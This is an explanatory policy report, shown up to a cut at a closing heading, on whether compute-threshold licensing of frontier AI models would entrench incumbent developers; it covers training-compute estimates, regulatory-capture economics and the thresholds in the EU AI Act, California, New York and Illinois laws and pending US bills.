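# Would compute-threshold licensing entrench incumbent frontier AI developers?

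## What is compute-threshold licensing, and what would count as entrenching incumbents?

Compute-threshold licensing is a proposal to require AI developers to get a government licence before they train or release a model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train. American laws and bills usually set this threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union uses 10^25, but for duties other than licensing.

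Critics of compute-threshold licensing, including open-source developers and start-up investors, think it would shield the few leading companies from competitors trying to catch up. Supporters answer that small developers never come near the threshold, so the rule cannot hurt them. Testing these predictions about competition requires some definitions.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 AI chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a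 year to perform 10^26 FLOP.

For language models there is a standard shortcut:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token: about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each parameter should change. The formula is approximate, but it matches an official European example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that example as a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives after rounding.

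Take DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

V3's estimated training compute is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. This estimate counts only active parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, but most of its layers hold 256 specialised blocks and send each token to only eight of them. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model well over the European threshold.

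Whether to count compute used after the main training run, such as for fine-tuning, is a harder question. The EU's AI Act includes it in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually came to about 1% of the main run's compute and partly because downstream developers fine-tune models so often that re-measuring the total each time would be impractical. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so the first reason is now weaker.

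### Why regulators chose compute

A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the run starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Regulators worried about dangerous models would presumably prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing a finished one is slow and open to dispute.

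Compute also loosely tracks capability. Heim and Koessler say that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Because these relationships are imperfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would therefore use the threshold as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations of those models to decide which precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view.

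Compute is also an attractive basis for a threshold because it is expensive, which bears directly on competition. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they admit is optimistic. A threshold that high spares universities and most start-ups without a special exemption.

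They also argue, though, that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. An opponent of licensing could reasonably cite this condition against them. Notification easily meets it. Licensing meets it only if regulators use compute to decide who must apply and a better measure to decide who gets a licence.

The main weakness of any fixed threshold is that training methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Models as capable as those the rule once covered then fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it over time. But chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $19 million four years later. Smaller firms could then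 afford to train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The regulator has to choose between missing capable models and burdening smaller companies.

The efficiency trend helps challengers because a developer with better methods may be able to build a competitive model while staying exempt. The trend therefore makes the threshold a lower barrier to entry, as well as a poorer detector of risk.

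### The ladder from disclosure to licence

Governments can attach very different duties to the same compute threshold. The lightest is disclosure, which requires the developer to publish information such as its safety policy or test results. Reporting requires it to send information to a public authority, and an outside audit requires an independent party to check its work. A developer under these duties can still train and release models without permission. Licensing requires the developer to get permission first, which the authority can refuse or later revoke.

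Licences could apply at more than one point. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketches a scheme in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith favours licensing as an option but warns that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies.

Politicians have used the word "licensing" loosely. Senator Josh Hawley called for licensing in 2023 and then, in Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), described his idea as closer to disclosure with some guardrails. It is more useful to call a scheme licensing only if the authority can refuse an application. A scheme that grants a "licence" to everyone who files a form is a reporting requirement, whatever its legal name.

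Disclosure and reporting requirements are both in force in some jurisdictions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety frameworks. In the EU, duties on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties go beyond disclosure and reporting, but the provider does not need permission first.

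American federal law has moved the other way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included outside audits, in September 2024.

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a licensing requirement based on training compute. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe compute thresholds that trigger reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring, as well as a draft law by scholars in China that mentions compute as one criterion. Their account predates the legislation of 2026, so the absence of a compute-based licence is probable but unconfirmed. If none exists, evidence about the effects of compute-threshold licensing has to come from lighter duties on AI developers and from licences in other industries.

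### How the dispute began

The debate over licensing took its present form on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke the licences, then safety tests and independent audits (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In his written statement, he referred more softly to "licensing or registration requirements", which leaves open whether anyone could be refused (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

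Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the licensing threshold should fall. Altman said that an amount of compute would be the easiest threshold to set, and that the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. Either way, he wanted a different, lighter framework for start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers below the threshold.

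At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, said one of its risks was regulatory capture, with rules so burdensome that only the big players could meet them. Senator Cory Booker had asked a little earlier whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman expected only a small number of providers at the very front and saw both danger and benefit in that, since fewer providers would be easier to monitor. His answer is slightly worrying for challengers, because a licensing agency might also come to find it convenient to have few licence-holders.

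Reaction outside the hearing quickly split. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) quoted Florian Douetteau, head of the software company Dataiku, in favour of the idea. Alex Ratner, head of the start-up Snorkel AI, called the argument "self-serving" and thought regulation so early would solidify the lead of the largest firms. "Moat", an investor's word for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business, became the lasting metaphor. A memo by a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, had leaked a few weeks earlier, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that open-source models were overtaking both. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* compared the memo with the testimony and concluded that Altman wanted Congress to create a moat because the market had not provided one.

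OpenAI repeated on 22 May that models below a significant capability threshold should be exempt from licences and audits. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, interpreted this exemption as an attempt to keep most AI unregulated, but still accused the company of seeking help to corner its market. By July, Howard (2023) was arguing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power. Altman's position had shifted by May 2025, when he asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

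Some early criticism ignored the exemption and objected to needing a licence "to train models", which is a much broader rule than the one Altman described. Gans makes a stronger argument in *The thing about AI I am worried about*. Start-ups begin small and scale up if they succeed, and investors pay for the chance of that success. If success brings a licence requirement, with its delays and with criteria that incumbents helped to write, the start-up is worth less to investors today, even though the rule does not yet apply to it.

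The accusation of moat-building is also largely about motive, which is a poor guide to how much a proposal would harm competition.

### What would count as entrenchment

In this report, an incumbent is a developer already at the frontier when the rule takes effect. A challenger is one that could take business or technical leadership from an incumbent. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the number or strength of challengers, compared with what would have happened without the rule.

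The definition depends on comparing outcomes with and without the licence, because frontier training is expensive under any law. Suppose three firms train above 10^26 FLOP when a licence comes in and three do so five years later. The licence may have changed nothing, or it may have kept out four others that would have arrived by then, and the number of firms alone doesn't show which happened. "Lasting" excludes a delay of a few months, unless the delay makes a young company lose its next round of funding. "Strength" covers challengers that survive but release late or raise less capital. The baseline also depends on existing law. In Europe, the effect of a new licence would be only what it added to the duties already in force, which is less than the effect of going from no rules to a licence.

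A challenger can stand in one of three places, and the rule would reach it differently in each:

- **Above the threshold.** It bears the same duties as the incumbents, usually with less revenue to pay for them, and it has to wait for permission while they sell models that already have it.
- **Just below the threshold.** It owes nothing today, but its next model would cross the line. It can apply for a licence, hold its training runs down, or try to get more capability out of the same number of operations.
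- **Far below the threshold.** It has no duties and may even gain if the rule slows the leaders. Any harm is indirect, through investors who look ahead as Gans describes, or through the loss of open-weight models that larger developers would otherwise have released for it to build on.

A developer's position depends on where the threshold is set, and it can change as the developer grows. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer starting from V3 would cross the European threshold in about ten months and the American one in about two and a half years. Thresholds therefore exempt small developers, but a growing challenger may not stay exempt for long if it catches up by using more compute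 rather than by using it more efficiently.

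## How is a compute threshold supposed to protect incumbents?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the basic argument in mid-2023 in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Licensing would limit development of the most advanced models to a handful of companies. A few large technology companies already stood to profit most from generative AI, and licensing would add to their lead. It would also give them more say in later policy debates, because they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

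Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a licence that applies only above a compute threshold would work for a few years at most, because training costs keep falling and eventually too many people could train such a model for anyone to police. This objection seems to conflict with the first one, since a licence that nobody can enforce doesn't keep many competitors out. Both can be true if honest firms obey the rule while others ignore it, or if a few years are enough to make a lead permanent.

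Falcon, their example of a cheap and capable open model, is also less worrying than it sounds, because its developer would not have needed a licence under a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Training took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

Howard argues that people with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one faster, so a lead tends to grow. If that is right, even a delay of a few years could do lasting damage to a challenger. He also objects that a licensing board would have the final say over who may build the most powerful technology, which would create a strong incentive to capture the board. He would accept disclosure rules and rules on high-risk uses, but he opposes making developers ask permission to match the state of the art.

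Other statements that people cite against licensing are less specific. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. The signatories warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition, but they don't mention licences or compute. Mozilla's Mark Surman connected this concern to licensing in *A Third Way on AI*, where he quoted Kapoor and Narayanan against licensing large language models.

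Some developers of decentralised AI, who want to train models on computers with many locations and owners, are blunter. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics* claims that regulators are beginning to require licences to build AI, but doesn't name any such rule. Its better argument is that whoever wins the next election would control the licences. Prime Intellect (2024), which builds tools for decentralised training, also wants to spread power over AI, but its launch post doesn't discuss licensing.

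Claims that licensing concentrates an industry are more common in these texts than explanations of how it does so. It could happen in at least four ways, and an exemption for small developers blocks only some of them.

### Why a firm might welcome a costly rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of why industries seek regulation, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, control over who may enter, restrictions on substitutes, or fixed prices. Subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money, whereas control over entry keeps the profits with the firms already there.

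A licence to train frontier models controls entry in this sense. If it also discouraged large open-weight releases, it would restrict a substitute too.

Stigler's claim is too strong as a general law. A ProMarket article written fifty years later lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate it with the idea.

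Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can favour large firms, because they handle its financial and administrative burdens more easily. His examples are drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. This view is more useful for judging compute thresholds because it doesn't depend on anyone having lobbied for the rule or having had bad motives.

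It may still seem odd that a firm would want a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why it might. They model a dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small rivals that follow it. When a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, their model implies that the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

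Here ΔMC is how much the rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit. For each $1 rise in price, the rivals supply s more units and customers buy d fewer. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, even if no rival goes bankrupt. Suppose s is 3, d is 1 and ΔMC is $1. The price then rises by 75 cents, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than 75 cents to its own average cost.

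The formula fits AI imperfectly. A safety plan or licence application costs about the same whether the developer then answers a million queries or a billion, so it hardly changes the cost of answering one more. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) deals with costs of this kind. Fixed costs affect competition by determining whether a firm stays in the market.

Suppose each firm in a hypothetical market earns, before fixed costs, $144 million a year if there are four firms, $225 million if there are three and $400 million if there are two. With fixed costs of $150 million each, the market supports three firms, and each makes a profit of $75 million. If a rule then adds $76 million to every firm's fixed costs, three firms would each lose $1 million, so one leaves. The remaining two make $174 million each, more than double their old profit, even though the rule adds the same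 amount to every firm's costs.

This explains how an incumbent could gain from a rule that treats all firms equally. But the rule in the example had to raise fixed costs by half, a large increase. A much smaller one would push out only a firm that was already close to leaving. The incumbent also has to be confident that it will be one of the firms that stay.

### Fixed costs weigh more on small firms

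Suppose that complying with a licence costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for a company with $50 million.

If the law exempts the smaller company, that company pays nothing and the disadvantage disappears. The defenders' point about exemptions therefore fully answers the concern about this particular mechanism.

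It would also be unusual for the company with $50 million in revenue to train above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated that a single final training run of that size would cost about $70 million, which is more than the company's revenue. The company would have to rely on investors' money, so its capital may be a better guide than its revenue to what it can afford. If it had raised $1 billion, the $10 million would be 1% of that each year, which is annoying but probably not decisive.

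Real challengers can also be larger than the example suggests. Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, reports that demand for the company's products has passed $100 million in annualised revenue. If Prime Intellect trained a model large enough to incur the $10 million cost, that would be just under 10% of its revenue.

A fixed cost therefore protects incumbents only if a challenger is above the threshold and poor enough for the cost to change its plans. The $10 million figure is illustrative, and the measured cost of existing rules could be quite different.

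### A threshold can discourage growth

An exempt developer may decide to stay exempt. Suppose crossing 10^26 FLOP would bring the same $10 million annual cost. A developer that would earn an extra $5 million a year from a model slightly above the threshold does better to stay below it, while one that would earn an extra $100 million from a much larger model crosses anyway. The rule deters developers that would otherwise have gone only slightly over the threshold.

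Staying below the threshold becomes a bigger disadvantage over time, though. If training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year, a developer that starts level with the leaders and then stops at the threshold will be using a sixteenth of their compute two years later. It will fall behind unless it finds much better training methods or the regulator raises the threshold. A firm serving a small specialised market might stay below the threshold indefinitely, but it probably would never have challenged the leaders.

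If the compliance cost is modest, this mechanism seems more likely to delay serious challengers than to remove them. A licensing requirement also makes companies that cross the threshold wait for approval and risk refusal, which could easily matter more than $10 million to a company that has staked most of its capital on one model. Howard's objection is strongest against licensing, because if the threshold is near the frontier, nobody can catch up by scaling without first asking permission.

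### Incumbents can shape the standards

Somebody has to decide what a licensed developer must do. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that lawmakers who lack expertise could turn to the firms they want to regulate, and that the resulting safety rules could also protect those firms from competitors.

If a standard required a large internal testing team and a secure facility of the kind the leading laboratories already run, those laboratories would pay almost nothing extra to comply, while an entrant would have to build both. Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at virtually no cost to the dominant firm. Some standards, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release, might be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet at any price.

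Incumbents can capture a regulator without intending to, and Nous Research accordingly defines regulatory capture as a tendency that may be "intentional or not". Engineers at a leading laboratory may sincerely believe their own procedures are the right ones, and a regulator without its own experts has little basis for disagreeing.

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, gives some support to this worry. It predicts a highly concentrated market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, because incumbents control six assets that a developer needs alongside its technical ideas: safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, private training data, and the data that users generate.

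However, the prediction doesn't depend on licensing, and those last four assets would favour incumbents under any law, so much of the concentration that follows licensing might have happened anyway. Standards should add most to concentration when the law prescribes incumbents' methods instead of the results a safe model must achieve, and when the regulator can't test models itself.

### Investors may avoid legal uncertainty

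Gans argued that a start-up loses value today if success would later bring a licence requirement. As an invented example, suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of reaching the frontier, where it would be worth $2 billion, and is otherwise worth nothing. It is worth about $200 million now. If investors expect the authority to refuse one application in five, its value falls to $160 million. If they also expect approval to take a year and want a 25% annual return, its value falls to $128 million, a loss of more than a third while the start-up is still far below the threshold.

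An exemption for small developers doesn't remove this loss. But the loss harms competition only if it hits challengers harder than incumbents. This is likely when incumbents can pay for training out of revenue, but less likely when they also depend on raising money.

Start-up investors make a related case. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discusses the firm's view that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave research and development alone. The firm also wants to avoid regulatory capture that would further entrench large technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz should know what makes investors nervous, but it owns stakes in start-ups, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

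The size of this effect depends on how predictable licensing decisions are. If the criteria are public and the authority approves nearly everyone who meets them, investors have little to fear. A clear law could even raise valuations by ending the long argument over what the law will be. The effect is largest when officials can refuse a licence on vague grounds, particularly if they can also revoke it later.

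### Rules on the largest firms could help challengers

The same economics can work in favour of challengers. If a rule raises only the dominant firm's costs, its rivals gain customers. Even Stigler found that regulation often treats small firms generously. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input of oil, and the largest received 3.8%. He explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. An industry can therefore obtain regulation that doesn't favour its largest firms.

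A compute threshold matches this pattern only roughly, because it depends on the size of the model, not the company. It could cover a start-up that puts all its money into one large training run, but miss a large company that trains many models just below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base frontier regulation on the developer instead, for example on its total annual spending on AI research and development. This could exempt the start-up while covering the large company.

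The benefit to challengers is probably small if compliance is cheap. An incumbent that spends 0.015% of its revenue on it has no reason to raise its prices or release its models later. A heavier burden, such as a slow licence, would help exempt challengers more, since they could release new models while the leaders waited, but it would also discourage challengers about to cross the threshold.

### What evidence would decide the question

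The mechanisms make different predictions, so a fall in the number of frontier developers would not be enough to confirm any one of them.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Smaller developers above the threshold cancel large training runs, and compliance takes a large share of their budgets | Compliance costs little compared with one training run, or the law exempts every developer that would struggle to pay |
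| Deterred growth | Models cluster just below the threshold after the law passes, and their developers had the money and chips to go further | Developers cross the threshold without slowing down |
| Standards | The rules copy incumbents' existing procedures, and entrants fail them despite having equally safe models | Incumbents have to change their procedures, or entrants comply using methods of their own |
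| Investors | Funding falls for start-ups approaching the threshold when a bill advances, and recovers if the bill fails | Funding for these start-ups moves in line with funding for similar ones outside the law's reach |

Models might cluster below a threshold because of the law, or because better training methods let developers use less compute. Having two thresholds helps distinguish these causes. If the law is responsible, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP among developers that sell in Europe and just below 10^26 FLOP among those that face only American rules. There is no reason to expect better methods alone to produce clusters at those numbers.

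The veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024 offers a possible test of whether compute thresholds deter investors. If the bill had deterred them, funding for start-ups that expected to cross its threshold should have improved after the veto, relative to other AI start-ups. But SB 1047 would have required audits, not licences, so finding no improvement would be only weak evidence that a licence would not deter investors.

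## Which developers do existing and proposed thresholds cover, and which do they exempt?

The three American state laws on frontier AI impose a few light duties on any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and heavier duties only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU imposes its strictest duties based on compute rather than revenue, and its threshold is ten times lower. A start-up with little revenue and one very large training run would therefore face only the light duties in California but the full set in the EU.

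California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee that day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

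| Law or proposal | Trigger | Firms it covers | Main duty | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 FLOP | Any developer above the threshold | Report training and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the AI Office | Any provider on the EU market, whatever its revenue | Notify the AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force for these models since 2 August 2025 |
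| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of training compute, plus expensive fine-tunes of such models | Any developer above both thresholds, whatever its revenue | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Light duties for every developer above 10^26, heavier ones for large firms | Transparency reports and incident reports. Large firms also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
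| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, except universities doing academic research | As SB 53 in most respects. Large firms also file a statement with the state | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 in most respects. Large firms also need an annual independent audit | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | 10^26 FLOP. Higher tiers start at over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, then over $5 billion and $10 billion, all over 36 months | Every developer above 10^26, in three tiers | Transparency reports, then a safety framework and annual audit, then continuing outside assessment | In committee |
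| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Over $100 million of compute at US cloud prices, and $500 million in annual revenue from the system | Companies that operate such a system and offer it to others | Keep the ability to shut the system down, and report incidents | In committee |

The state laws may not last in their present form. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three as laws the FRONTIER Act would displace, although Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state rules in force.

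### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a developer once it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold.

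Whatever its revenue, the developer must then:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to get in touch
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
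- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models
- allow employees who work on these risks to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

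None of these duties is much work for a company that can afford such a training run. The basic transparency report would probably fit on one page, and developers can meet the requirement with a model card, the technical summary they often publish anyway.

The heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must then write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten topics. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

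A large developer must also summarise in each transparency report its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must also provide an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns.

SB 53's basic duties apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but some summaries of the law omit this lower tier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That is roughly right for the safety framework requirement, but not for the basic duties.

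The distinction may matter less in practice because the penalties also depend on size. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation that the attorney general can seek from large frontier developers. A challenger with less revenue has fewer duties and apparently doesn't face that penalty.

SB 53 is also relevant to the concern that incumbents will write the standards. According to the Legislature's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the law partly turns their existing practice into a legal duty. But only firms with over $500 million in revenue have this duty, and they mostly have to describe their own approach. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. An entrant that reaches the revenue threshold can therefore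 write a framework around its own methods, so the law's basis in incumbents' practices is only a weak barrier to entry.

### How New York and Illinois adopted the same trigger

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS also describes a second tier for distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this tier in response to DeepSeek-R1, the cheap Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

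Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), drop the cost test and adopt California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

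Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Incumbents got lighter duties, but the change in who bears those duties favoured challengers.

The original act would have fully covered a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $350 million training run, but the amended act puts it in the lower tier. An established company with $2 billion in revenue and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP now faces the heavier duties, even though its run would fall below the old cost threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, that run would cost about $84 million.

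New York did lose one useful feature of the cost test, since a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more compute as chips get cheaper. At the same price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, it would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP four years later. The 10^26 threshold doesn't adjust, so more small developers will gradually cross it and take on the basic duties.

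New York also has a scheme that Gluck describes as registration, though it slightly resembles licensing. Gluck reports that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers only the developer's identity, ownership and contact details. The developer must also pay a share of the department's costs.

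Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The law is stricter than the other two, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first in America to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

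Illinois's annual audit is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three state laws, and firms with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from it. The revenue threshold therefore matters more in Illinois than in California, where crossing it adds less to a firm's duties.

These thresholds can also change, which matters to investors in a start-up that hopes to cross them in a few years. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to enact them. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The department would have to consider the burden on small businesses each time, but a start-up still couldn't be sure what threshold it would eventually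 face.

### The European rule

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the lower level starts at 10^23 FLOP and requires a provider to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs about $70,000, so even a very small company could cross the threshold.

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider faces stricter duties. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, so a developer with unusually efficient methods can't be sure of staying exempt.

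Article 52 of the AI Act allows a provider to contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks because of the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the full duties apply. The wording concerns the model rather than the company, so a provider presumably couldn't succeed by arguing that it is small and compliance is expensive.

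The Act's preamble says that small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, should have simpler ways to comply. This may reduce paperwork, but it doesn't lift the presumption or remove the stricter duties. There is no European equivalent of the $500 million revenue threshold.

CSIS reports that the final version of a voluntary code of practice requires outside evaluation unless a comparable model is already considered safe enough or the provider can't find suitable experts. The exception for comparable models could help a challenger that is only catching up with the leaders, if it can show that the models are comparable.

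The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much more likely than the American threshold of 10^26 to cover a young company. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million, which a start-up can pay out of an ordinary funding round. The defenders' claim that compute thresholds exempt small developers is therefore much stronger for the American threshold.

### The case for revenue tests

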